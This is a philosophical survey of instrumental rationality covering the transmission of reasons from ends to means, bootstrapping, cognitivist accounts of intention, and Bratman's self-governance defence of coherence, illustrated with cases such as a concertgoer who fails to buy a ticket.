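White's other objection to transmission applies even when everyone does what they ought. In *Intention and Prediction in Means End Reasoning*, he imagines a free afternoon that he could equally well spend with his friend Gilly, who lives north across the river, or at a Van Gogh exhibition to the south. He has sufficient reason to visit Gilly and must cross the river to do so, so he seems to have a reason to cross it. But if he has decided on the exhibition, crossing would be a waste of time. Anna's stamp raises the same problem once she has decided to phone.

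Raz has a partial answer, since he thinks people have reason to take the steps in a plan only if they have adopted it. Kolodny, and Brunero in earlier work, propose that the intention matters as evidence that a step will help achieve the end. If White intends to see the exhibition, walking south will probably get him there, while crossing the river will probably achieve nothing. On Kolodny's version, the strength of a reason for a step depends partly on how likely the step is to help.

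White objects that this brings back a form of bootstrapping. Suppose the reasons for one end, *X*, weigh 9 and the reasons for a rival end, *Y*, weigh 10, but you intend *X*. Suppose too that a first step towards *X* has a 90 per cent chance of leading to it, while a first step towards *Y* has only a 10 per cent chance, because you are unlikely to follow it up. If we multiply weights by chances, the reason for the first step weighs 8.1 for *X* and 1 for *Y*. You then have more reason to pursue the worse end because you chose it. A defender could reply that you should change your mind, which would reverse the chances. But White's point is that your stubbornness should not affect whether you have enough reason to take the steps it commits you to.

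His own solution changes what the reason is a reason for:

If a person has a reason to do something, and a certain action is necessary for doing it, then she has a reason to perform that action as a means to it.

White therefore has a reason to cross the river in order to see Gilly, but no reason merely to cross it. He compares this to having a reason to reach the office just before a nine o'clock meeting. Arriving then means arriving before noon, but arriving at eleven would not satisfy the reason. In another example, he has strong moral reasons to join a protest, but joining it would prevent him from visiting his mother in hospital. That could justify skipping the protest in order to visit her, but not in order to watch repeats of *Seinfeld*. The principle also fits the case of the unused ticket, because the reason is to buy a ticket in order to hear the concert, and someone who buys one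 and stays at home has not done that.

One might object that a doctor's reason to give a dying patient a lethal painkiller should depend on the patient's pain and wishes, not on whether the doctor secretly wants revenge. White replies that, whatever the doctor intends, she has a reason to give the drug in order to relieve the pain. If she gives it out of revenge, she has not done what she had reason to do, even though that would also have involved giving the drug.

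On this account, an intention determines which question the person is answering, without adding weight to any option. Once White has settled on the exhibition, he is choosing between walking north to get there and walking south to get there, and he has no reason to walk north to get there. This explains why Anna should not buy a stamp as part of a plan to phone, but not why she should keep to the plan, since she has as much reason as before to buy a stamp in order to write. White assumes that the intention is not up for reconsideration.

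### Worthless ends

White also describes a man who decides, for no good reason, to turn every square tile in his bathroom by 90 degrees. He will have to tear up the tiles, turn them and fix them down again. If his decision gave him a reason for each step, it would give him a reason to do the whole job, because the job consists of those steps. On the transmission view, he has no reason to do the job, so none passes to the steps, however efficiently he plans them.

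Raz says the same about murder. We may admire a murderer's skill, but his being rational about the means has no value, and he has no reason to take them, even to avoid irrationality. Schroeder had objected that if the capacity for rationality is valuable, there must be a reason to avoid each failure of it. Raz answers that the ability to swim is also valuable, but that does not make every swim worthwhile.

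If the man with the tiles buys the adhesive and then never starts, he may be irrational, but he has not neglected any reason to start. Once he has torn up the floor, his need for a bathroom floor gives him a reason to fix the tiles down again.

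## Explaining coherence through belief

Suppose the man with the bathroom tiles still intends to turn them and believes that he must now intend to tear them up, but does not intend to. The wide-scope requirement counts this combination as irrational but does not explain why. Cognitivists about practical reason offer an explanation. They hold that intending to do something involves some belief about what one will or can do, so if a person's intentions do not fit together, their beliefs do not either.

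Bratman coined the name "cognitivism" in 1991 for David Velleman's view that an intention is a kind of belief and that reasoning about what to do is a kind of reasoning about what is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this from a more modest version, which claims only that intentions involve beliefs and that requirements on belief explain some of the requirements on intention.

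Ordinary speech gives the idea some support. "I am going to take the train" can express either an intention or a prediction, and Paul Grice noticed that it is odd to say "I intend to do it, but I might not". In *Why Cognitivism?*, Levy (2018) finds none of the standard arguments compelling, including the one from such expressions. A golfer facing a difficult putt would more naturally say that she is going to try to make it than that she is going to make it.

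### From intentions to beliefs

The strong belief thesis holds that anyone who intends to do something believes that she will do it. In *Cognitivism about Practical Rationality*, Brunero shows how this thesis could explain the demand for consistency. If it is true, someone who intends to travel to New York this afternoon and also intends to travel to San Francisco, but believes that she cannot do both, has three beliefs that cannot all be true. Desires can conflict without irrationality because someone who merely wants to go to both cities need not believe that she will go to either.

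The explanation of means-end coherence takes more steps. Suppose the concertgoer intends to go on Sunday but does not intend to buy a ticket, and is aware of this. If the strong belief thesis is true, she believes:

1. I will go to the concert.
2. I will go only if I buy a ticket.
3. I will buy a ticket only if I now intend to buy one.
4. I do not now intend to buy one.

The first belief comes with her intention to go. It follows from the first two that she will buy a ticket, and from this and the third that she now intends to buy one, which contradicts the fourth. If *g* stands for "I will go", *t* for "I will buy a ticket" and *i* for "I now intend to buy a ticket", her beliefs are:

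*g*, *g* → *t*, *t* → *i*, ¬*i*

Even if she has not noticed that she lacks the intention, she may violate the principle of closure: rationality requires that, if one believes *P* and believes that if *P* then *Q*, one believes *Q*. Her first three beliefs commit her to believing that she intends to buy a ticket.

The wide-scope requirement allowed three responses, and each removes the contradiction. If she gives up the concert, she loses the first belief. If she stops thinking that she needs to intend to buy a ticket, she loses the second or third. If she forms that intention, the fourth becomes false.

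The derivation doesn't imply that there is any reason to buy a ticket. The beliefs conflict whether or not the concert is worth attending, and staying at home resolves the conflict. Cognitivists can therefore say that the decision to go puts the concertgoer under rational pressure without adding any reason to go. They can also explain why this pressure seems different from that of an ordinary reason, since a high price can outweigh a reason to buy a ticket but cannot make contradictory beliefs consistent.

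### How much belief an intention involves

Gilbert Harman, Velleman and Kieran Setiya all accept the strong belief thesis, but they need to distinguish intentions from other beliefs about the future. Harman first described an intention as a conclusion of practical reasoning, and later as a belief about one's own action that can guide and motivate that action through practical thought. Setiya's view is similar to Harman's later one. In Velleman's early account, an intention is an expectation that brings about its own fulfilment, with help from a general desire to understand oneself. Bratman objects that if I expect to trip over a step or mispronounce a word, this desire should move me to do that too.

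Clark argues in *Intentions, Intending, and Belief* that intending entails a belief, even though the belief is not part of the intention. The derivation would still work, since it only requires the belief to accompany the intention.

Ratoff (2023), in *Radical Cognitivism about Practical Reason*, goes much further and tries to reduce everything practical to belief and evidence. On this view, intentions are predictions, reasons for action are a kind of evidence about what you will do, and choosing a means is inferring the likely causes of what you predict you will bring about. Such evidence counts as a reason only if it concerns something you will do as an end or as a means to one. Evidence that you will offend your host, for example, is not a reason to offend him, because offending him is neither your end nor a means to it.

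But a decision to go to the concert does seem to be evidence that you will buy a ticket to get in. If so, the decision gives you a reason to buy one, and the bootstrapping problem returns. White raised a similar difficulty in *Intention and Prediction in Means End Reasoning*, using a case in which a person's stubborn attachment to the worse of two ends gave her more reason to pursue it. Cognitivists avoid this problem only if they keep reasons for action separate from evidence about what people will do.

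Wallace thinks intention involves much less belief. Someone who intends to do something need only believe that it is possible. People can think an end possible without thinking it good, so the account also applies to the man who buys rum at midnight against his better judgement. The concertgoer would believe that it is possible for her to go, that this is possible only if she intends to buy a ticket, and that she does not intend to buy one. Wallace says these beliefs are inconsistent.

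Brunero replies that this misdescribes the second belief. What she thinks impossible is going without intending to buy a ticket. If ◇ means "it is possible that", her beliefs are:

◇*g*, ¬◇(*g* ∧ ¬*i*), ¬*i*

These are consistent because she could still form the intention. Similarly, Hank may be staying out of Tennessee today even though he could go to Nashville and could not do so without going to Tennessee.

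Brunero repairs the account by requiring only that someone who intends to do something lack the belief that she certainly will not do it. The concertgoer believes that she does not intend to buy a ticket, and that if she does not intend to buy one, she certainly will not go. Closure then requires her to conclude that she certainly will not go, or to revise one of those beliefs. If she draws the conclusion, she no longer intends to go.

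Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a prisoner seems to count against even this weak thesis. He is certain that he will break down under torture, yet he intends not to. Brunero suggests that the prisoner really intends to hold out for as long as he can, which the prisoner does not think impossible.

Weakening the belief makes it harder to explain why intentions must be consistent. It is possible that I will go to tonight's game and possible that I won't, so on Wallace's account I could intend both without having inconsistent beliefs. Robert Audi's view, as Brunero presents it, is that intending to do something involves believing that one is more likely than not to do it. This rules out intending both to go and not to go, but it doesn't rule out some larger sets of inconsistent intentions. Suppose a farmer grows five kinds of fruit and brings four of them, chosen at random, to market each day.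 Each kind has an 80 per cent chance of being there, so I can consistently believe of each that I will probably buy it. It is still irrational to intend to buy all five when I know only four will be there.

| What intending to do something involves | Account | Can one intend it while unsure of success? | Do contrary intentions bring inconsistent beliefs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believing that one will do it | Harman, Velleman, Setiya | No | Yes |
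| Believing that one probably will | Audi | If success seems more likely than failure | For a pair, but not always for larger sets |
| Believing that it is possible | Wallace | Yes | No |
| Not believing that one certainly won't | Brunero's repair | Yes | No |

### Intending without confidence

The strong belief thesis conflicts with ordinary descriptions of difficult tasks. A man may intend to lift a heavy log off his porch without any view about whether he will succeed. Bratman's absent-minded cyclist intends to stop at a bookshop on the way home, but knows he tends to ride on autopilot and does not believe he will stop.

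Harman replies that such people intend only to try. Brunero argues that this reply saves the thesis but leaves it unable to explain some cases of incoherence. Suppose the man thinks he will fail to shift the log unless he intends to bend his knees, but he does not intend to bend them. He seems plainly incoherent. Yet he may believe he can try without bending his knees, since he did so last time and failed. If he intends only to try, he has not left out anything he thinks necessary to his end.

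Velleman also suggests that "intend" can mean either planning on an outcome or having it as a goal. Cullity draws a similar distinction between planning towards an end and planning from it, which means making further plans that rely on achieving it. The man with the log plans towards lifting it but not from lifting it. Neither distinction helps the cognitivist, because means-end coherence applies to the man's goal even though he does not count on reaching it.

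Velleman asks in return why a forgetful traveller should have to buy a ticket to Chicago if he is unsure he will ever make the trip. Brunero answers that he does not have to, because he can give up the trip. Velleman also argues that intentions could not coordinate people's behaviour unless everyone assumed the intentions would succeed. But a basketball player who knows that a teammate intends to score may get into position for the rebound, which would be pointless if he assumed the shot would go in.

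In *Trying Cognitivism*, Archer defends Harman's reply with a stricter account of trying. On this account, a person tries to do something only if she does everything that she believes is necessary for it and correctly believes is entirely up to her. Someone who says he is trying to start a car but refuses to put the key in the ignition is not really trying. If the man knew last time that he had to bend his knees and could have done so, he did not really try to lift the log either.

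On this account, the man who intends to try believes that he will do everything necessary that is up to him. He also believes that bending his knees is necessary and up to him, but does not believe that he will bend them. His beliefs fail closure, as do those of a teacher who believes that everyone in her class will pass and that John is in her class, but does not believe that John will pass.

Archer's reply works fairly well for the log but less well for the cyclist. If the cyclist thinks he may forget every step needed to reach the bookshop, none of those steps is entirely up to him in Archer's sense. Archer concludes that the cyclist can intend to try without believing that he will take any particular step. But then he also doesn't violate closure if he fails to intend to turn into the bookshop's street, a failure Brunero considered incoherent. Archer could say that forming the intention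 now is up to the cyclist, even if remembering it later is not, but that would not cover an intention he needs to have when he reaches the turning.

### Mistakes about one's own intentions

The derivation also assumes that people know what they intend. Bratman imagines someone who has moved his shopping trip from Friday to Thursday and then forgotten. He intends to go on Thursday but believes he intends to go on Friday, so he may not believe he will go on Thursday. Broome suggests limiting the strong belief thesis to intentions that people believe they have. The forgetful shopper would then not be a counterexample, but the cognitivist could not explain why means-end coherence applies to the shopper's intention to go on Thursday.

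Mistakes about the means are a harder problem for cognitivists. Suppose the concertgoer falsely believes that she intends to buy a ticket. Her beliefs are now consistent and include the one that closure requires, but she still lacks the intention she needs. Bratman's main challenge to cognitivists is to explain why she must form that intention rather than merely believe that she has it.

Setiya argues that a false belief about one's own intention is irrational here. But false beliefs are not usually incoherent. Brunero suggests that cognitivists might instead accept that the mistake excuses the person who makes it, just as wrongly thinking that the concert was free would. People can already avoid the charge of incoherence through a false belief about what they will intend later, as when someone wrongly trusts himself to complete the paperwork for a house next year. This position is possible,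 but it makes means-end coherence depend on people's beliefs about their intentions as well as on the intentions themselves.

### Prediction and decision

Brunero's most serious objection is that people who followed the requirements on belief would almost always have to abandon their ends, even when they had excellent reason to pursue them and could easily take the means. When beliefs conflict, one should normally give up the belief with the weakest evidence. The concertgoer can tell by introspection that she does not intend to buy a ticket, and she has little evidence to the contrary. If her belief that she needs a ticket is also well supported, then on the evidence she should conclude that she will not go.

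A cognitivist might reply that the concertgoer need not treat her lack of an intention as a fixed fact, because she can change what she intends. But to decide whether to change it, she has to consider whether buying a ticket is a good idea, which is not a question about evidence.

Hieronymi (2026) makes this difference precise in *Prediction and Decision*. A player who predicts that she will lose a match and a player who decides to lose it both expect to lose. The first reaches this view by asking whether she will lose, and the second by asking whether to lose. Evidence about her opponent's skill bears on the first question, while the advantages of losing bear on the second.

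Now suppose each player believes that she will lose only if she intends to miss the next shot, and neither intends to miss it. The player who has only predicted a loss should revise her prediction, but she has not neglected a means. The player who has decided to lose can either give up her plan or form the intention to miss. The same conflict of beliefs calls for different responses, so it cannot fully explain what is wrong with the second player.

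Hieronymi argues that predicting what you will do, however confidently, is not the same as deciding to do it. If neuroscientists tell you that they will make you decide to take a walk at lunchtime, you may be certain that you will go, but you still have to make the decision. Certainty does not prevent you from deciding, either. You may believe a close friend who tells you that you will adopt a child, and still be working towards a decision.

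Another old objection to cognitivism is that people usually form intentions without sufficient prior evidence that they will carry them out. Grice complained that if intentions involved beliefs, deciding would be "licensed wishful thinking". Harman and Velleman reply that a person may form a belief without prior evidence if she knows that forming it will make it true and give her the evidence. Critics compare this to believing that one can leap a chasm because the belief would guarantee success, and doubt that such a belief would be rational. Hieronymi suggests that people are entitled to rely on their own agency until something shows that they cannot, and so may move directly from reasons for acting to a view of what they will do.

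If that is right, the concertgoer can decide whether to go by considering the concert and Monday's meeting, rather than the evidence about her present intentions. Requirements on belief might still explain why she has to change something, but her reasons for acting would determine what she should change.

### Means that are suitable but not necessary

Most means are not strictly necessary, and cognitivism handles these cases better than it first appears to. Someone who intends to go to Alaska may believe she will get there only if she now intends either to fly or to sail. On the strong belief thesis, she also believes she will get there, so by closure, she is committed to believing she intends one or the other. If she knows she intends neither, her beliefs conflict. But cognitivism does not require her to intend to fly in particular.

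The strong belief thesis can also explain part of Cullity's requirement to take means that do not frustrate one's other ends. If a person believes that she will achieve each of her ends, she is committed to believing that she will achieve them all. If she also believes that she will do so only if she chooses a holiday destination by September, closure commits her to believing that she will choose one by then. Wallace's weaker thesis does not support this argument, because ends that are each possible may not be possible together.

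Neither thesis explains what is wrong with choosing a needlessly bad means. The commuter who keeps a taxi waiting outside his office until five o'clock can correctly believe that he will get home and achieve everything else he intends. His fault is that he is wasting money, and his beliefs can be consistent while he does it.

A means that only improves the odds is even harder for a cognitivist to explain. Suppose the concertgoer thinks there is an even chance that a friend will give her a ticket, and she does not intend to buy one. She does not believe that buying one is necessary, so the derivation does not apply. A cognitivist could say that her evidence does not support her confidence that she will go. Buying a ticket would correct that, but so would becoming less confident. If she keeps the concert as a goal but leaves it to chance, there may be nothing wrong with her beliefs, even though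 a ticket is cheap and she badly wants to go.

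## Whether there is reason to be coherent

Someone whose intentions do not fit together can ask why that matters. Many rules require things of people without giving them any reason to comply. In Philippa Foot's example, etiquette requires a person to answer an invitation in the third person if it came in the third person. A guest who answers such an invitation with "Yes, see you on Friday" has broken the rule, but she may have had no reason to follow it. In *Two Accounts of the Normativity of Rationality*, Way contrasts etiquette and freemasonry with morality and prudence, which seem to have real authority over people, and asks whether rationality has such authority too.

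If the rules of rationality are like the rules of fencing, the concertgoer broke one when she kept her plan without intending to buy a ticket, but she may have no reason to correct this. In *Ambivalence, Incoherence, and Self-Governance*, Brunero raises two difficulties for the view that she does. It is hard to say what the reason is, and a reason to be coherent may also be a reason to take the means necessary for coherence, even when that is implausible, as in Setiya's case of the smoker who cannot stop intending to smoke.

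Broome, in *Rationality*, distinguishes rationality as a property, which people, beliefs and even traffic schemes can have, from rationality as a source of requirements. In *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013), he finds no satisfactory argument that rationality gives people reasons, but he leaves open whether it does. This agnosticism does not weaken his case against bootstrapping, but it leaves him with little to say to a concertgoer who admits that she is irrational and does not care.

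### Kolodny's challenge

Kolodny argued in *Why Be Rational?* (2005) that people have no reason to be rational as such. A man might believe, without good grounds, that he has conclusive reason to take a drug. Kolodny thinks that rationality requires him to intend to take it, at least while he keeps the belief. If people always had reason to do what rationality requires, the man would have a reason to intend to take the drug only because of his mistaken belief.

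A wide-scope requirement would avoid that result, but Kolodny also doubts that anyone can say what the reason for coherence is. Coherent attitudes often help people get what they want, but not always. In Cullity's example, someone can earn a million dollars by taking a pill that makes them incoherent. Coherence might instead be worth having for its own sake, but Kolodny, in a later paper that Brunero quotes, calls it "outlandish" to place such "psychic tidiness" beside pleasure, friendship and knowledge.

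Kolodny still has to explain why rationality seems to have authority. On his transparency account, the pressure people feel comes from the reasons they believe they have. The man who believes he has conclusive reason to take the drug feels that he must take it because of the merits he believes it has. The thought that it would be irrational not to take it adds no further pressure. When a friend calls him irrational for leaving the drug in the cupboard, she is pointing out that, as he sees it, he ought to take it, whether or not she agrees.

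This account works well for people who fail to do what they think they should, but less well for the concertgoer. The ticket does not seem to her worth buying, so apparent reasons cannot explain why failing to buy one looks like a further mistake. Kolodny could answer that her only mistake was deciding to go. In *The Myth of Practical Consistency* (2008), he denies that there are requirements of coherence on intentions as such, a conclusion close to Raz's claim that instrumental rationality is a myth. Jason Bridges objects to the transparency account more generally, arguing in *Rationality, Normativity, and Transparency* that it fails to explain why rationality appears normative if it is not.

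### Rationality as responding to reasons

In *The Normativity of Rationality* (2017), Kiesewetter argues that being rational consists in responding correctly to the reasons available to one, which depend on one's evidence. Errol Lord defends a similar view in *The Importance of Being Rational* (2018), but for him the relevant reasons are those a person possesses. Roughly, she possesses a reason when she is in a position to know the relevant fact and knows how to use it as a reason. Both philosophers reject the picture of rationality as a set of rules whose authority needs a separate defence.

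If being rational consists in responding to one's reasons, then someone who asks why she should be rational is asking why she should respond to her reasons, and it would be odd to demand a further reason for that.

But this establishes the authority of reasons, and coherence has only whatever authority it derives from them. The concertgoer had decisive reason to stay at home, so her decision to go was a poor response to her reasons, but not buying a ticket was a perfectly good one. On this view, her decision to go was her only failure of rationality, whereas Cullity counted two.

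It also has trouble with the optional shopping trip, since each attitude of the person who does not intend to get on her bike seems an acceptable response to her reasons. A defender might reply, often correctly, that an intention she will never carry out wastes her attention, so she has reason either to get on the bike or to give up the trip. But this reason would disappear if the intention did not waste her attention, and it would be outweighed if somebody paid her enough to keep the intention. In both cases she would be just as incoherent as before.

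Another possibility is that rational requirements have an authority of their own, different in kind from that of ordinary reasons. Verbeek calls this view "two flavor theory" in *On the Normativity of Intentions* and rejects it. One problem is that a keen fencer could claim the same special authority for the rule requiring a salute. Unless we know what this authority is, we cannot tell whether the rules of fencing have it too.

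### The benefits of planning

Bratman has tried harder than anyone to find an actual reason for coherence. His first reply to the challenge is pragmatic. Planning is very useful, but only to people whose plans are generally coherent, so everyone has good reason to be disposed to plan coherently.

The objection is that this justifies the habit without justifying each exercise of it. J. J. C. Smart made the same objection to utilitarians who follow a generally useful rule even when breaking it would plainly do more good, a practice he called rule worship. The concertgoer's lapse probably did her good, since it kept her at home to prepare for Monday's meeting. Coherence is usually beneficial, but that gives her no obvious reason to have been coherent about this concert. Ferrero (2014), in *Diachronic Structural Rationality*, makes the general point that a norm whose authority depends on its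 benefits has no authority in cases that lack them, although the demands of rationality seem to apply with the same force every time.

A pragmatist can reply that nobody can turn a habit off just when it stops being useful. That is a good reason to put up with the habit's occasional bad results, but it does not count in favour of the results themselves, and Bratman accepts that he needs something more.

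### Coherence as part of self-governance

He supplies it in *Intention, Practical Rationality, and Self-Governance* (2009), which defends the claim that there is normally a reason to conform to the norms of consistency and means-end coherence "in the particular case". The argument for means-end coherence goes roughly like this:

1. A person governs herself in some matter only if there is a fact about where she stands on it, and this guides what she thinks and does.
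2. If she intends an end and believes that she must now intend a certain means, but does not intend it, there is no clear fact about where she stands on that end.
3. So being coherent about an end is part of governing herself with respect to it.
4. She has a reason to govern herself.
5. A reason for something is also a reason for what it necessarily involves, at least where she is able to achieve it.
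6. So she has a reason to avoid this incoherence.

The idea of where a person stands comes from Harry Frankfurt, who used it to explain what makes some of a person's desires truly hers. Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, values it because it lets him describe self-governance without imagining a little person in the head who directs what she does. On his account, the agent's practical standpoint governs, and it includes her plans and her policies about how much weight to give various considerations.

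Brunero illustrates the second premise with his son, who intends to go on a bike ride but does not intend to do his chores. The son believes that he will go only if he does the chores, and that he will do them only if he intends to. He is in favor of the ride, since he intends to go, but he is not prepared to do what he believes is necessary for it. On Bratman's view, there is no clear answer to the question of where he stands.

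The third premise is meant to close the gap left by the pragmatic reply. A habit of coherence is a cause of good results, but it can sometimes fail to produce them. Coherence about the bike ride, however, is part of the boy's governing himself in that matter, just as getting the notes right is part of playing a piece well, so he cannot do so without it.

As for the fourth premise, Smith observes that Bratman assumes it.

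### Why most ends gain no support

The argument gives a reason to be coherent without giving a reason to pursue the end. The boy can make his attitudes coherent either by deciding to do his chores or by giving up the ride. A traveller's case shows how this avoids the problem in the Paris case. Suppose that the reasons for going weigh 9 and the reasons for staying at home weigh 10, but the traveller reasonably thinks that either would be fine. He intends to go and believes that going requires him to intend now to book a seat, but he does not intend to book one. Suppose also that governing himself in this matter is worth 3.

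| What he does | Merits | Self-governance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intends to book, and goes | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Gives up the trip and stays at home | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| Keeps the intention without intending to book, and stays at home | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Both ways of becoming coherent gain the same amount, so staying at home is still better than going by 1. If the intention to go had itself been worth 3, going would have scored 12 and staying 10, and his decision would have made going what he ought to do.

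This depends on his being able to give up the trip, so Bratman denies that Setiya's smoker has a reason of this kind.

The table also depends on the traveller having no settled view about which option is better. The concertgoer, by contrast, thinks she ought to stay at home. If she bought the ticket, she would be coherent about the concert but would be acting against her own judgement, which Bratman normally counts as a failure of self-governance. In her case, self-governance favours dropping her intention to go, which seems right.

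Self-governance seems to favour the wrong option in the case of Iago, the villain who sets out to destroy Othello in Shakespeare's play. According to Smith, Bratman's 2009 essay ends with worries about him. Iago's plot expresses his deep malice. If he dropped the plot out of mere laziness, he would be coherent, but his conduct would no longer follow from where he stands. If he takes the means to his end, it does. Self-governance would then add weight only to committing the crime.

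The reasons against a murderous plot are so strong that this might never matter. Suppose instead that a spiteful man plans a small insult, and that the reasons against it outweigh the reasons for it by 2. If governing himself is worth 3, and he can do so only by going ahead, he now ought to deliver the insult. The same arithmetic made trouble for the view that intentions are reasons. Here the extra weight comes from the man's whole standpoint and not from a bare decision. But Bratman includes plans in a person's standpoint, so a decision could sometimes help change what the person ought to do.

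Bratman might say that governing oneself out of malice has no value. The malicious would then have no reason to be coherent, although an incoherent Iago seems no less irrational than an incoherent saint. Or he could accept that there is a slight reason to deliver the insult, much as Schroeder accepts that the axe-murderer has a very weak reason to sharpen his axe. Smith calls the 2009 argument a defence of a kind of bootstrapping.

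### Whether incoherent people lack a standpoint

Brunero raises two objections to Bratman's use of Frankfurt. The first is that the account produces too few reasons, because a person can be incoherent even when it is clear where they stand. Frankfurt's unwilling addict could be such a person. His desires conflict, but he is wholeheartedly on one side. Suppose he intends to quit and believes that to do so he must now intend to ring a clinic, but the craving keeps him from forming that intention. He is then incoherent, even though it is clear that he is against the drug.

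Bratman could appeal to the other half of his first premise, that self-governance requires an agent to be guided by his standpoint as well as to have one, since the addict is not guided by his. But giving up the plan to quit would not help the addict govern himself, because it would make him coherent but take him further from his standpoint. Self-governance favours ringing the clinic, so the reason has become a reason for one particular way of restoring coherence.

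The second objection is that the account produces too many reasons. There is also no clear place where an ambivalent person stands, so she would have a weighty reason not to be ambivalent. But Brunero's son had mixed feelings on the last day of elementary school, happy about the summer and sad to leave his friends, and there was nothing wrong with that. In Brunero's more serious example, Sally is choosing between an academic career in philosophy, which she would find fulfilling, and a job in Silicon Valley, which would let her give far more to charity. She identifies with both concerns.

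Frankfurt would not see this as an objection. He calls ambivalence a "disease of the will" and thinks it is as irrational as holding contradictory beliefs, because it keeps people from acting effectively. Brunero replies that Sally could become a philosopher and succeed at it while still regretting the charitable gifts. She might do better if she were wholehearted, but having a less than fully effective frame of mind is much less serious than contradicting oneself.

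Bratman can give a better reply than Frankfurt's. He discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man who must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French, and who regards the two values as incomparable. Bratman thinks the young man can govern himself whichever he chooses, because each choice expresses something he values. In the same way, Sally could govern herself once she had decided, however mixed her feelings. The objection still counts against any version of the account that requires a standpoint to be wholehearted.

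In *Synchronic Plan Rationality*, a paper for a 2025 conference, Yonatan Shemmer argues that an appeal to self-governance cannot show that people have reason to conform to these principles on every occasion. He thinks general reasons to conform are enough for Bratman's larger purpose, which is to establish that plans are central to how people deliberate. This would take the dispute back to the pragmatic reply. Anyone who accepts it must also accept that some incoherent people, on some occasions, have no reason to change anything.

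### The 2012 principle

So far the argument has concerned a person's attitudes at one time. Suppose Sartre's young man decides to stay with his mother, then changes his mind and leaves to fight, though he has learned nothing new. He governed himself when he made each choice. Yet if he kept changing his mind, he would never do either thing properly, and Bratman thinks something has already gone wrong.

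In *Time, Rationality, and Self-Governance* (2012), Bratman proposed a principle to cover such cases. Put roughly, it is irrational to do all of the following:

- intend at one time to do something at a later time,
- remain confident throughout that one's grounds adequately support that intention, and
- abandon the intention when the later time comes.

The principle applies to the young man because grounds can be adequate without being decisive. It does not apply to the traveller who has found the mistake in his reasoning about Paris, because he no longer thinks his grounds for going are adequate.

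Ferrero (2012), in *Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality*, explains why such a principle is hard to write. A rule that people should keep intending whatever they intended before would be bootstrapping, since it would apply even to someone who no longer saw any merit in the plan. If the rule applies only while she still thinks her grounds are adequate, the earlier intention can become redundant, because those grounds alone would make it rational for her to have the intention now. Bratman's principle avoids this second problem only where the grounds support more than one option, because the earlier intention then singles out one of them.

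Bootstrapping may return here too. A person can satisfy a wide-scope requirement on her present attitudes by giving up her end, but she cannot satisfy the 2012 principle by undoing what she intended last week. When the time comes, she can only keep the intention or lose confidence in her grounds, and she cannot honestly lose confidence if those grounds really are adequate. Broome's rule of necessary detachment, which let him derive a requirement from the unalterable fact of a promise, would then let us derive a requirement to keep the intention. Bratman can reply that the principle never requires anyone to do what she thinks she has inadequate reason to do. But last week's decision can still rule out an option that would otherwise be open. Ferrero calls this "practical conservatism" and finds it unacceptable. His own principle about retaining intentions allows a person to switch to an alternative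 that she considers equally well supported.

Bratman has since looked for a better argument. In the 2017 essay he restates his earlier one, that intentions have the function of settling questions over time, and that governing oneself over time consists partly in their serving that function. He concedes that this argument is not conclusive. A critic might say, as Ferrero does, that intentions have the function of holding a plan together only as long as the agent thinks the case for it is strong.

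Bratman's newer argument compares one person at different times with several people acting together. When two people paint a house together, each intends that they paint it partly by way of the other's intention, and each adjusts to the other's plans for the details. Bratman finds much the same structure in someone who decides in the morning how to answer certain questions at an evening interview. In the morning she intends to give those answers by way of the intention she will have in the evening, and in the evening she intends to follow through on that decision and fill in the details to match. In this sense she acts "together" with herself. The influence runs only forward in time, as it does among generations of masons who build a cathedral.

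The comparison helps explain why someone would value keeping to a plan for more than its neatness. It is less clear that it shows anything wrong with changing one's mind. Two painters can agree to stop halfway and go to the beach, and their having acted together until then does not count against stopping. The young man needs only his own agreement to change his plan. Sergio Tenenbaum accepts Bratman's argument about attitudes at a single time, but doubts in *On self-governance over time* (2021) that it extends to attitudes at different times.

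### Why govern oneself?

David Enoch's *Agency, Shmagency* (2006) challenges any attempt to base norms on what it is to be an agent, including Korsgaard's and Velleman's. Suppose they are right that nobody counts as an agent without a certain aim. Enoch imagines a "shmagent", who is very like an agent but lacks that aim. If we tell her she is not really an agent, she can reply that she is happy being a shmagent. Similarly, trying to checkmate your opponent may be part of what it is to play chess, but that gives you a reason to try only if you have a reason to play.

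Bratman's argument is less exposed to this than some, because it does not try to derive a reason from a definition. According to Levy's *Normativity and self-relations* (2014), Bratman and Velleman both hold that coherence matters because it is necessary for a relation to oneself that matters independently. That relation is being intelligible to oneself for Velleman and governing oneself for Bratman. Enoch's question therefore becomes one about the fourth premise, namely why anyone has a reason to govern herself.

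One answer is that we have no alternative to accepting norms of coherence. Ferrero describes the view that these norms are part of what makes attitudes belong to a single subject. If so, nobody can sensibly question the norms while treating a set of attitudes as one person's. Attitudes in complete disarray may indeed fail to belong to a single subject. But the concertgoer is still one person, since we can easily say whose intention it was and who failed to buy the ticket. Enoch would add that being unable to escape a norm does not give you a reason to comply with it.

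Bratman relies more on what people value. In the 2017 essay he suggests that people who govern themselves over time have self-governance over time as an end, and that this end is worth having. He does not claim that governing oneself at a particular moment requires such an end, since a person's concerns for her work and her friends can guide her even if she doesn't care about self-governance. Someone like that could ask Enoch's question sincerely. Bratman (2016), in *The Rational Dynamics of Planning Agency*, also asks whether planning agents would, on reflection, still endorse living as planners, and points to how much planning contributes to other important features of their lives. This is a reasonable answer to someone wondering whether to be a planner.

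The concertgoer plans most of her life well and does not see why failing to buy one ticket should matter. Bratman can say that she failed to govern herself about the concert, and that this was a real but minor loss. But then her reason to be coherent was also minor. It would have been much weightier if the incoherence had concerned her career, though she would have been no more plainly incoherent.

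## Choosing between equal or incomparable options

Some philosophers who are wary of bootstrapping make an exception for choices that the merits of the options cannot settle. A person in the position of Buridan's ass, faced with two equally good piles of hay, would simply pick one, say the left-hand pile. Perhaps her decision then gives her a little more reason to eat from the left than from the right. That seems less objectionable than the result in the Paris case, because both piles were already good options and her decision does not make a bad one good.

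The two piles are exactly equal, so a small improvement to either would settle the choice. If more hay is better and someone adds a handful to the right-hand pile, she should eat from the right. A small improvement often does not settle harder choices. Suppose a woman is choosing between becoming a philosopher and a trapeze artist, and after long thought judges that neither career is better. If they were exactly equal, an extra hundred pounds a year for philosophers would make philosophy the better choice, but it would be strange if so small a sum decided the question.

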